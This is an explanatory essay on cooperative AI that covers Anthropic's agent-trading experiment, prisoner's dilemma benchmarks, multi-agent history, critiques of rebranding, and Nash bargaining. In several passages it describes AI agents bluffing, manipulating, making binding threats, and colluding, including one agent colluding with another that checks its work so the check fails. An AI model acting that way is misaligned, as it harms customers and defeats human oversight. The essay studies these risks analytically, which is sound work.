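# Cooperative AI and the charge that it rebrands developers' work on multi-agent safety

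## What cooperative AI studies and what its critics allege

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems, and the people and organisations they act for, can find arrangements that leave all of them better off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out its agenda. Seven of the paper's eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The field covers bargaining and price-fixing between software agents, and the accidents that large groups of agents could cause. AI companies pay for some of this research, employ some of its founders and sell the kind of agent it studies. Because of this overlap, critics allege that cooperative AI is partly a rebranding exercise, in which companies present work they wanted anyway to the public as safety research.

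### A bicycle and two agents

The sale of a folding bicycle shows the basic set-up. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each a budget of $100, and had copies of Claude do all the trading. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how an employee named Rowan wanted a bike, and a colleague, Celine, had one that was about ten years old and needed repairs. Celine's agent asked for around $75. Rowan's agent, which Rowan had told to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, offered $55, and the two agents settled on $65. Neither employee approved the price, because Anthropic did not let anyone step in once trading had started.

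In this field, an agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, so Rowan and Celine were principals. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that builds and sells advanced AI models. In Rowan and Celine's case, Anthropic built both agents, employed both principals and wrote up the result, whereas in an ordinary market the two agents might come from rival developers.

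Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Haiku got worse deals on the whole and did not notice. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 meant even, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05.

An agent can serve its principal poorly without the principal finding out. A better model would presumably ease this problem, which is between one person and one agent. Cooperative AI mostly studies a problem that remains even when every agent is excellent at its job.

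### Why good agents can get bad results

In a variant of the bicycle sale, each agent must choose, before discussing price, whether to be candid about what its principal would accept or to bluff. If both are candid, they quickly find a fair deal worth 3 to each principal. If one bluffs while the other is candid, the bluffer's principal gets 5 and the other principal gets 0. If both bluff, the haggling uses up most of the value and each principal gets 1. Rowan's payoff comes first in the table.

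| | Celine's agent is candid | Celine's agent bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan's agent is candid | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Rowan's agent bluffs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rowan does better if Rowan's agent bluffs, whatever Celine's agent does. Bluffing gets Rowan 5 instead of 3 if Celine's agent is candid, and 1 instead of 0 if Celine's agent also bluffs. An agent that faithfully pursues Rowan's interest will therefore bluff. The same reasoning holds for Celine's agent, so both principals end up with 1 when both could have had 3.

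This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of how individually sensible choices can add up to a bad result for everyone. The payoffs only need to follow the order T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5 here), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector (0).

Neither agent in the example disobeyed its principal or misread an instruction. Alignment research tries to make an AI system do what its principal intends, so it would have nothing to fix here, and a more faithful agent would only bluff more reliably. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a human and the machine below them, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between principals whose interests all count. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and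 colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about AI assistants that act for users, that competent agents can serve their principals rationally and still produce poor collective outcomes.

Developers could perhaps train their models to cooperate, and some models already do. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios, which OpenAI's GPT-5.1, itself one of the 15, had written from a public catalogue of AI risks. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Across the prisoner's dilemmas, the models picked the cooperative action 47% of the time on average, but Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 98% of cases and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. These are single choices about written situations by models from 2025 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how today's agents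 behave in a live market.

The spread between models matters more than the average. Two principals who both use Claude would nearly always get 3 each. If Claude played Grok at those rates, Claude's principal would get 0 and Grok's would get 5 in about 96 games out of 100. A customer who expects to meet agents like Grok therefore has a reason to avoid the cooperative model, and Willis and colleagues warn that competition may push deployed systems towards aggressive play. That pressure could be weaker than the theory implies, given that Anthropic's employees could not tell a worse deal from a better one. Still, one developer's good training does not determine what happens when its agents meet another developer's.

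### Where interests meet and part

The room for cooperation depends on how far the parties' interests overlap. In a common-interest situation, whatever is better for one party is better for the others too, as when two players of the card game Hanabi share a single score. Parties can still fail in such situations. In the scenarios from Cobben and colleagues where the parties mainly had to match each other's choice, models picked the best action 80% of the time.

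Zero-sum situations, such as chess or two-player poker, are at the opposite end. One side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate about. Mixed-motive situations lie between the two extremes. The bicycle sale was one: any price between the least Celine would take and the most Rowan would pay was better for both than no sale, but within that range, each extra dollar for Celine was a dollar less for Rowan. The prisoner's dilemma is also mixed-motive, since both parties prefer 3 each to 1 each, but each would like to be the one who gets 5.

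Most work in the field concerns mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties, 144 different games are possible, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet the famous successes of game-playing AI came in zero-sum games. To check whether this was a general bias, they sorted papers by keyword and counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), roughly 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a crude way to classify papers, but a gap of that size probably reflects a real difference.

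### Four skills that make cooperation possible

The 2020 agenda divides the abilities that agents need into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrates them with self-driving cars.

Understanding means predicting what others will do and inferring what they know and want. A self-driving car, for example, has to estimate whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. Some cooperation fails only because this understanding is missing. Two people might both be happy to work on the same project, but one wrongly assumes that the other prefers something else.

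Parties often know each other's preferences but still have several reasonable plans to choose from, so they need to communicate. A car that detects debris on the road can warn the cars behind it, and two agents that can each safely join a shared plan only if the other does too can tell each other that they will join. Communication becomes less reliable as the parties' interests diverge, because each gains more from misleading the other.

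In the prisoner's dilemma, neither of these skills is enough. Both agents already know every payoff, and either can break a promise to be candid without penalty. Commitment, the ability to make a binding promise, would help. In the driving example, a car wants to cross several busy lanes, and another driver will make room only if the first car can credibly promise to keep moving and not settle in front. In the bicycle game, Rowan's agent could bind itself to be candid if and only if Celine's agent is candid. Celine's agent would then choose candour, which brings Celine 3, over bluffing, which brings 1. An unconditional promise from Rowan's agent would have failed, since Celine's agent could have bluffed and collected 5.

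Institutions are the rules and norms around a deal, and they can change the game. A congestion charge does this by charging drivers for the delay they cause one another. Repeated dealing can also change the game. Suppose that after each sale there is a probability p that the same two agents will meet again, and that each stays candid until the other bluffs, then bluffs for ever. Candour is worth 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − p). Bluffing now brings 5 once and 1 a round afterwards, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Candour is therefore worth at least as much as bluffing when p is one half or more. A marketplace's public records of who bluffed can have the same effect among strangers. When Cobben and colleagues tried several such changes to their games, good outcomes rose by up to 31%, and bringing in a mediator worked best.

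Each of these skills can also be used to do harm. An agent that understands others well can also manipulate them, and an agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Dafoe and colleagues made this point in 2020, and it comes up again in the dispute over whether the research makes AI safer.

### How bargaining, collusion and group safety fit together

Bargaining is how parties with mixed motives divide a gain they can only achieve together. When it fails, they lose the gain or, in worse cases, fight. Collusion is cooperation among some agents that harms others or defeats the purpose of the setting they are in, such as when two shops' pricing agents keep prices high at the shoppers' expense. Multi-agent safety is the study and reduction of harms that arise from interactions among agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds and organises much of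 the field, sorts those harms into miscoordination, conflict and collusion in its *New Report* of February 2025. Under that scheme, better bargaining is a remedy for conflict, but the same skills produce collusion when the wrong agents use them with each other. For example, if one AI system checks another's work, making the two better at cooperating could ruin the check.

The boundaries of cooperative AI are less clear. A CAIF employee who wrote the beginner's guide *Cooperative AI* collected six descriptions of the field, found them confusing, and concluded that people working in it had not agreed on a definition. The guide treats preventing serious harm from several very powerful AI systems as one part of cooperative AI, alongside helping large numbers of humans cooperate. Funders have lately preferred the language of safety. This vagueness affects every test of the charge, because the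 share of money that comes from developers and the share of ideas that are new both depend on which projects are counted.

### The charge, taken apart

Nobody appears to have made the whole charge in one place. Critics have made parts of it, usually about AI safety in general, so applying them to cooperative AI is an inference. The charge combines four claims. The relabelling claim is that cooperative AI is older multi-agent research under a more appealing name. The funding claim is that the field's money and governing posts come from developers or from people with a stake in them. The usefulness claim is that the research mainly supplies abilities that developers need for their products. The selection claim is that developers' money and framing determine which problems people study and call safety.

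The charge of relabelling is stronger if the same people were working on the same problems with the same methods before and after 2020, and mainly changed what they called the work. New problems, or results from combining separate fields, would weaken it. The agenda calls firmly for more than an umbrella term, though it also favours the name because it advertises a social purpose. Its citation count supports both sides. Moving from zero-sum games to mixed motives was a real change for machine learning, but a small one for the older multi-agent literature, where the zero-sum share was only 4%.

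More recently, in June 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a fund for research on the safety of interacting agents. Rohin Shah, who directs the company's work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet" (Heaven 2026, *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*). Yet the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which contains the call for proposals, credits a line of earlier work that starts in 1986. Shah may have meant that the field is small and scattered, which is compatible with a long history of earlier work. A critic could fairly reply that saying the field does not exist helps the company present itself as the founder.

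The funding claim is the easiest to check, at least in principle. Evidence for it would come from grant records and from trustees' employers and shareholdings. Large contributions from governments, or from donors without holdings in AI companies, would weigh against it, especially if those donors also chose the projects. The known connections are enough to justify checking. The agenda paper led to a $15 million foundation, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary from GovAI, the research centre that Allan Dafoe founded. Dafoe, the paper's lead author, also helped found CAIF, and was a director at Google DeepMind when the careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed him for its podcast.

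To support the claim that the research is mainly useful to developers, critics need evidence that it improves negotiating skill and smooth teamwork far more than it improves the detection of collusion or protection for people outside the deal. Showing that developers can use the research is not enough, because they can use almost any research on agents. Several authors have worried about this balance in safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends work on cooperation, provided it does not speed up general capabilities too much. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined a similar concern by checking whether models' scores on safety tests simply rise with their general ability. Their summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, reports a high correlation for around half of the tests.

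That check gives different results for the two experiments above. Bargaining skill seems to rise with general ability, since Opus beat Haiku, and 46% of Anthropic's participants said they would pay for such an agent, which is close to a market research finding. Willingness to cooperate follows no such pattern in the scores from Cobben and colleagues, where the tiny Llama 3.2 3B chose the socially best action 72% of the time, GPT-5.2 63% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. (Weak models may simply choose the option that sounds nicer.) So the usefulness claim could well be right about some of the field's topics and wrong about others. Applicants to the 2026 call for proposals are also asked to show why "commercial interests are unlikely to solve this problem", and for-profit companies can join projects as partners but can't lead them. Those rules are some evidence against the claim, but the list of projects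 that win funding will be better evidence.

Selection is the hardest claim to test, because a study that nobody funded leaves little trace. Evidence for it would include topics that shift with a developer's priorities, or good proposals that fail because they are awkward for the sponsor. The claim would be much weaker if funders with no stake in AI companies independently chose much the same problems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) comes closest to making the claim in print. It argues that money and framing have made superintelligence look more urgent than questions such as democratic governance, and it cites OpenAI's grants for aligning superhuman AI and $336 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

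Those examples all concern alignment, however, and people in cooperative AI have a related complaint that alignment gets too much of the attention. CAIF and its partners call a focus on individual models insufficient, and Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that it is not enough for each model to behave well on its own. AlgorithmWatch's criticism would extend to cooperative AI only if the same pattern appeared there. A possible instance is the list of priorities in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026): test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity and commitments, and oversight. All four assume that millions of agents will soon interact, and none covers whether companies should release agents on that scale. But a technical research fund would probably have technical priorities whoever paid for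 it, so the list is weak evidence by itself.

Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. University researchers could rename their old work without any developer funding, which would make the relabelling claim true and the funding claim false. If a developer paid for most of a field but left every choice of topic to others, the funding claim would hold but the selection claim would not. Selection can also happen without grants, through hiring or through what a well-known laboratory calls urgent. Research can also benefit both developers and everyone else. For example, a reliable way for agents to make binding promises would sell products and also get Rowan and Celine from 1 to 3.

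A sponsor's interest does not make a finding wrong. The arithmetic of the prisoner's dilemma is the same whoever funds the paper, and readers can check an experiment's design and data. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that its agents could trade, yet it published the result that customers with the cheaper model did worse and could not tell. The interest does affect which experiments a company runs. Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff, in a market it says it did not make especially competitive, and the experiment does not show how those agents would treat a stranger whose agent came from another company.

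## How the field was named and what existed before it

When *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* appeared in December 2020, researchers had already been designing software that bargains and makes promises for more than thirty years. The charge of rebranding is therefore partly true. It is less clear how much the new name changed the work, or why the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) later began to use different words for it.

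### Deals between programs before 2020

In *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1984), Rosenschein and Genesereth formally modeled agents that have different goals but can talk and make promises to each other. They showed that communication can resolve some conflicts between such agents, and that some mutually beneficial plans cannot be arranged without it. Researchers called the wider area distributed AI, and later multi-agent systems. In *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) recalls that the field was originally named "cooperative distributed problem solving", and that its guiding image was a team of experts tackling a problem too hard for any one of them. The word "cooperative" was therefore part of this kind of research from the start, and DeepMind's researchers did not introduce it.

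Many of the early papers concerned agents that, unlike a team of experts, did not share a goal. Sarit Kraus, an Israeli computer scientist, studied such agents throughout the 1990s. In *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations*, Kraus (1991) wrote that distributed AI had dealt with negotiation "since its earliest years". The paper added the passage of time to the usual models, because agents whose preferences change during the talks will accept different deals. In *An overview of incentive contracting*, Kraus (1996) studied how one self-interested agent can get another to do a task for it by promising a reward, even when the second agent has no interest in the first one's goal.

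Kraus's best-known contribution to this history is *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments* (1997), which argued that "cooperation-not merely coordination" may improve the performance of individual agents or the whole system. Dafoe and colleagues credit her with making the case for studying mixed motives as well as pure common interest, and with calling for work across disciplines. She classified problems by how far the agents' interests overlap, whether they can build institutions, how many agents there are and of what kind, and the resources that communication and computation require. Dafoe and colleagues say this classification recurs in their 2020 paper, and it makes up a large part of that paper's framework.

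Mechanism design, which came into AI from economics, addresses the same problems by assuming that every agent will pursue its own interest and choosing rules under which this leads to a good result. Suppose several agents want Celine's bicycle, and it is worth $70 to Rowan. If the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, Rowan's agent should bid below $70 and try to guess how low it can safely go. If the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the agent gains nothing by guessing. Lowering the bid to $65 cannot reduce the price Rowan pays, but Rowan loses the bicycle if someone else bids $67. Raising it to $80 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $70 and $80, and then Rowan pays more than the bicycle is worth to them. Bidding $70 is the best choice whatever the others do, so an agent that acts only in Rowan's interest will bid honestly.

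Other researchers did more practical work, and Botti (2025) gives a short history of it in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*. Around 1990, a research agency of the US Department of Defense launched a project to let different programs exchange knowledge. It led to a language in which agents could ask, inform or negotiate in a standard form. A standards body for agent communication began work in 1996, and in 2002 several conferences merged into one on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). In the late 2000s, a European programme studied software that negotiates agreements on people's behalf and uses records of trust and reputation to decide whom to deal with. Botti thinks that by 2010 researchers had partially solved the problems of coordinating many AI systems. Dafoe and colleagues are less positive, saying that progress was slow in some areas because the problems are complex, and that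 researchers had long known that open systems would need agents that can learn.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning was meant to supply such agents. Because all the agents are learning at once, a behaviour that worked for one of them last week may stop working. Much of this research gave all the agents the same reward. Dafoe and colleagues note that a well-known 2005 review by Panait and Luke was mostly limited to that case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025) cites two exceptions. Sandholm and Crites studied learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1996, and six researchers modelled agents that draw on a common resource in 2017. Two of the six researchers, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, later co-wrote the 2020 agenda.

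### Choosing the word "cooperative"

Allan Dafoe and colleagues wrote a first draft in August 2019 and prepared the published version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, was the only author who did not list DeepMind as an affiliation. Kate Larson listed both DeepMind and the University of Waterloo. The paper says that most of the authors had a background in multi-agent research and that the successes of deep learning and reinforcement learning shaped their outlook. For the most part, the same people were doing similar work before and after the new name.

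They also explain why they wanted a new name. They compare cooperation with safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness, which all name a quality that researchers want AI to have. They write that labels such as "multi-agent AI", "game theory" and "strategic interaction" "don't communicate the social goal of the research". They chose the name partly for its social message and said so openly, so critics don't need to guess at a hidden motive.

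A name of that kind can help researchers as well as public relations, because it implies a standard of success. A program that plays two-player poker better than any human is at best a by-product for a field called "cooperative AI", though it would be a triumph for one called "strategic interaction". Dafoe and colleagues wanted this shift from zero-sum games to social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma.

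*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* says the field is more than the union of older ones, and calls it an "independent bet" that certain conversations between them will be productive. It argues that the existing areas lacked a common problem to aim at, a shared vocabulary, and regular contact with biologists, economists and others who study cooperation. The bet was about what would happen if people adopted the name, so nobody could have checked it in 2020. The authors' call elsewhere to "reinvigorate research on Cooperative AI" implies that such research already existed.

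Cooperative AI was more than a new label, but its topics were mostly old. Each of the agenda's four skills (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions) had a counterpart in the earlier literature: models of teammates, message languages, incentive contracts, and norms for groups of agents. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" reviews much of this work, so accusing it of hiding its predecessors would be unfair. It mainly proposed changing who would work on these topics and with what tools. Machine-learning researchers, who cited far more work on zero-sum games than multi-agent researchers did, would apply deep learning to problems that Kraus and others had studied with game theory and hand-written rules.

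Groups outside DeepMind also saw an opportunity. Dafoe and colleagues mention a November 2020 paper from an American computing consortium that made a similar case, mostly about cooperation between humans and machines. They also mention a research agenda from the AI safety community that partly emphasised cooperation. This work makes it harder to portray the idea as one company's invention or to credit the new name with all the interest that followed.

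The agenda warned that without a precise scope, "Cooperative AI" might acquire an "amorphous cloud of meaning" and absorb neighbouring ideas such as aligned or trustworthy AI. That warning was sensible, and the field has only partly heeded it. The Cooperative AI Foundation sets real limits in its guidelines for *Research Grants 2025*. It generally excludes work on aligning one AI agent to one person, and says it is much less likely to rate highly research on agents that all share the same objective. Yet the foundation, whose mission is to improve "cooperative intelligence", still says on its website that researchers need to do more work to define the term.

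### Complaints from the older field

Several multi-agent researchers have recently complained that newcomers are renaming their work or ignoring it. They object mainly to products and papers that connect several language models and call the result "agentic AI". Botti argues that "agentic" and "multiagentic" are buzzwords for what computer scientists have long called agents and multi-agent systems, and fears that engineers will redo existing work. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) also notes a surge of such terms in a field that already had its own conference and journal.

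The most detailed complaint comes from La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, whose co-authors include Wooldridge. They write that much of the recent literature "appropriates the terminology" of multi-agent systems without engaging with the field's principles, and that frameworks from large companies cite only machine-learning research. In traditional multi-agent systems, agents act at their own pace, as people do when they exchange emails, and designers have to plan for messages that arrive at inconvenient times. Their survey found only 22 works on language models that explicitly modelled or discussed this, while a separate list of the literature contains more than 1,400 articles. They also looked at over 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that a group shows but its members do not show alone. Only a few of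 these papers defined a clear way to measure it.

These counts are better evidence of neglect than of harm. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that many developers think a central program directing several models is good enough for most practical tasks. The developers may well be right when a single company controls all the agents, but their view is less convincing when the agents belong to different principals, because no principal has a reason to accept another's central program.

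For that case, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) identifies a more specific gap in A2A, a protocol that lets agents communicate with each other, and MCP, another standard for language-model agents. Both specify how messages travel but do not address whether a negotiation is efficient, fair or hard to manipulate. Mechanism design was made for agents that represent competing principals. Yet developers have given Rowan's and Celine's agents a way to communicate without adopting any rules for the sale.

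Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, reach a similar conclusion in a table of ten ideas from the older field. They rate six of them, including negotiation, mechanism design and reputation, as absent from agentic AI or hardly used, and the other four as present only in a weak form. In one of their examples, you want to avoid a visitor, so your agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. You want the host's agent to answer only if it already knows, rather than contact the visitor and explain who is asking. Older agent languages had separate message types for asking what an agent already knows and asking it to find out, whereas a language model has to infer the difference from ordinary English.

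*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) draws heavily on earlier work but finds that language models break several of that work's assumptions. Many formal methods assume that a program always responds to the same input in the same way, while a language model samples its output from a range of possibilities. The meaning of messages can also drift over several rounds without an obvious mistake at any step. Game theory has always allowed for players who act at random, so the objection about randomness applies more to message standards than to auctions or bargaining. Still, these differences mean that researchers who test old ideas on language models are doing more than renaming them.

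None of these papers makes the charge that cooperative AI took over older work, so applying their complaint to the field is an inference. That inference looks weak for the 2020 agenda, which cites decades of multi-agent research. The complaint applies much more strongly to developers' products. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that developers simply took over multi-agent research and gave it a nicer name, because La Malfa and colleagues object that companies took the vocabulary and left most of the research behind.

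### When coordination looks like kindness

A different criticism concerns the word "cooperation". In *Cooperation as a Black Box*, Nandi and Eliott (2025) argue that observers often mistake coordination for cooperation, and then mistake cooperation for good moral character. By coordination they mean managing tasks that depend on one another, whereas cooperation can also suggest a voluntary relationship or even concern for others. They compare the confusion to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck.

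Their main example is benchmarks for "cooperative" reinforcement learning, in which agents are trained only to maximise a shared score. Nothing in that training supports the conclusion that the agents are considerate or would treat a stranger well, though an observer may draw it from seeing them move together neatly. The same agents might ignore anyone whose welfare does not count towards the score, and two agents colluding against a customer could look just as harmonious.

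Nandi and Eliott also show that researchers have never used the word consistently. A 1993 paper by Tan called agents cooperative if they shared information or learned strategies, while later authors required them to share the same interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a program that follows a fixed rule cooperates if it picks the option called "cooperate". The ambiguity is much older than the 2020 agenda. Nandi and Eliott present their paper as a contribution to cooperative AI's priorities, but their argument shows a drawback of choosing a name for its social message. They cite experiments by Langer and colleagues in which the term used for an automated decision system affected how people judged it. A reader who hears that a company is working on "cooperative AI" might similarly assume that its agents will be helpful to everyone.

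The agenda's definition gives some protection against this mistake because it refers to the joint welfare of those involved, so readers can ask whose welfare counts. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) also helps by saying in its strategy that its grantees seek to "control" cooperation between AI systems, since encouraging it would sometimes be undesirable. But few people outside the field will read either document, and many more will see the name.

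### What a shared name can do

Dignum and Dignum, potential critics of the new name, accept that the AAMAS community "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work". If useful results on negotiation and reputation went unread while machine-learning researchers worked on chess and poker, the older labels were failing to attract readers. The best defence of the new name is that it could bring people to the problem who would never have attended an AAMAS conference. Dafoe and colleagues hoped it would also attract economists, political scientists and biologists.

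There is some evidence that naming the field brought separate disciplines together. In the first half of 2022, the Cooperative AI Foundation held seminars by the game theorist Vincent Conitzer, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh, and Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo of DeepMind. It also planned workshops at AAMAS and the big machine-learning conferences. These events show that people from separate fields met, but not that anyone learned something there they would otherwise have missed. A stronger defence against the charge of rebranding would need results that depend on combining fields, such as a bargaining method from economics that works on language models only after machine-learning researchers have adapted it.

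### From cooperative intelligence to multi-agent safety

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has changed its vocabulary since its founding. In 2021, it said its mission was to support research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, and two of its seminars in May 2022 had that phrase in their titles. Its 2024 strategy still defined the whole field as the study and development of cooperative intelligence. The mission statement in its call for proposals with a deadline of 18 January 2025 did the same, according to *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a Caltech notice to the university's researchers.

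On 19 February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report it presented as showing that safety research must extend beyond single systems. By 26 November 2025, *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* was using the phrase "multi-agent safety", and in June 2026 CAIF and its partners announced the $10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety.

The newer words have not replaced the older ones. Of the 13 posts from 2026 listed on the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) blog, two have "multi-agent" in the title and six have "cooperative" or "cooperation", not counting the charity's own name. The summer school and the fellowships are still for "Cooperative AI". In *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, Fernández Ashman (2026) quotes Hadfield, who chairs the trustees, on the need for AI "to achieve cooperation with and for humans". CAIF mostly uses the language of risk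 and safety for reports, policy memos and the joint fund.

One explanation for the shift is that the technology changed. In 2021, few people had an AI agent that could act for them, so it made sense to talk about the skills future agents would need. Once agents are in use, the harm they might do becomes a more pressing topic. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* says that AI use is now moving from one model helping one user to many agents dealing with one another, and that their interests will increasingly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* argued in June 2025 that competitive advantage would drive the adoption of such agents.

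Recent accidents and attacks came too late to have started the shift, though they fit this explanation. In August 2026, Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that three of the most prominent AI safety incidents of the past year had involved several agents. CAIF's 2025 report, which named multi-agent risks in its title, was already eighteen months old by then. CAIF had also raised the concern earlier, in the middle of its 2024 strategy, which says that "even systems that are perfectly safe on their own" may contribute to harm when they interact.

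The other explanation is that the word "safety" attracts money. CAIF does not say this in any document, so it is an inference from what the charity wrote and when. The joint fund is the best evidence, because its new wording came with new partners and a narrower scope. The 2020 agenda treated tools that help humans cooperate, such as tools for translation and better group decisions, as a central part of the field. In its 2025 grant guidelines, CAIF still listed tools for collective decision-making as an example of work it would welcome. But the joint call, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, excludes projects whose main aim is to help humans cooperate.

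Money seems less likely to be the original cause, however, because CAIF published its report on multi-agent risks almost sixteen months before the joint fund, when it already had a $15 million commitment of its own. It also addressed the report partly to policymakers, who have more obvious reasons to read about risks than about cooperative intelligence. The arrival of working agents probably explains most of the turn towards risk around 2025. The use of "safety" for a fund shared with Google DeepMind, while the summer school remained "cooperative", looks more like an effort to suit the audience, which includes donors.

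## Bargaining between AI agents

Rowan and Celine faced a bargaining problem when their agents haggled over the bicycle. Several deals suited both of them better than no deal, but they disagreed about which was best. Describing such a problem precisely means listing every possible deal with its payoff to each party, along with the payoffs if the talks fail. Companies that sell agents have an obvious use for research on bargaining, so the topic is a good test of the usefulness claim.

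### Nash's way of dividing a gain

Suppose two companies' agents have $100 to divide. If the talks fail, the first company can earn $20 elsewhere and the second earns nothing. An even split doesn't reflect this difference, so the first company would gain only $30 from the deal, while the second would gain $50.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their no-deal payoffs. If the first company gets x, that product is (x − 20)(100 − x). The gains add up to 80, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each company should gain $40. The first company therefore gets $60 and the second gets $40. This split gives a product of 1,600, compared with 1,500 for a 50–50 or 70–30 split.

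Nash proved that picking the deal with the largest product of gains is the only rule that satisfies four fairly modest conditions. The rule must never pick a deal if another one is better for both parties. It must treat the parties alike, so that swapping their positions swaps their payoffs. The chosen deal must stay the same if one party's payoff is measured on a different scale, or if deals that the rule would have rejected are removed.

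Even so, the rule favours the company with the better no-deal payoff. If the no-deal payoffs are a and b, the first company gets (100 + a − b)/2. It can raise its share by finding a better alternative or by making the second company's alternative worse. If a is $20 and b is $0, the first company gets $60. If it can credibly threaten to do $20 of damage to the second company when the talks fail, at no cost to itself, b falls to −$20 and its share rises to $70. The second company suffers the damage only if the agents fail to reach a deal, which sometimes happens.

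### Why capable agents fail to agree

One cause of failure is private information. Suppose Celine would accept anything above $40 for the bicycle, and Celine's agent thinks it is equally likely to be worth $50 or $70 to the buyer. If the agent can make only one offer, asking for $50 guarantees a gain of $10. Asking for $70 gains $30 half the time, or $15 on average, so a competent agent asks for $70. Half the time it loses the sale, although any price between $40 and $50 would have suited both people. The buyer's agent can truthfully say that $50 is the limit, but an agent whose principal would pay $70 has an incentive to say the same.

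The ability to make binding commitments creates another risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something they both want. Each learns what the other has done only after a delay, so both may lock in demands that add up to 120%. Each AI could prevent this by including an escape clause, a promise to back down if the other has already made an incompatible demand, but an opponent who knows about the clause can exploit it by demanding more, which gives each side a reason to leave it out.

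Agents can also fail to reach a deal because they disagree about what is fair, even when they know everything about each other and make no threats.

| | First party | Second party | Total | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Deal B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that maximises the total selects A and Nash's rule selects B, so each party can cite a respectable principle for the deal it prefers. If each agent insists on the rule that favours its principal, both principals get nothing. The agents could toss a coin, for an average of 8 and 3.5, but they would first have to agree to do so, and the second party would rather have B for certain.

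### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They argue that research on cooperation had mostly used games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which it is clear to everyone what cooperating would mean. Many real negotiations offer several ways to cooperate, each favoring a different party. One of the six authors was Allan Dafoe, by then at DeepMind, and three worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

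To test how much this matters, they let agents learn by trial and error in four games. Two of these, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, had one obvious form of cooperation. The other two had competing forms. In the simpler of those, each agent repeatedly chooses Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The researchers then paired agents that had learned separately, as agents from rival developers would have.

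In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, the pairs typically cooperated. In the games with competing forms, their scores fell slightly when both agents had learned the same idea of fairness and sharply when they had learned different ones. Some agents in the harder coin game made things worse by punishing the other agent after mistaking its idea of fairness for cheating.

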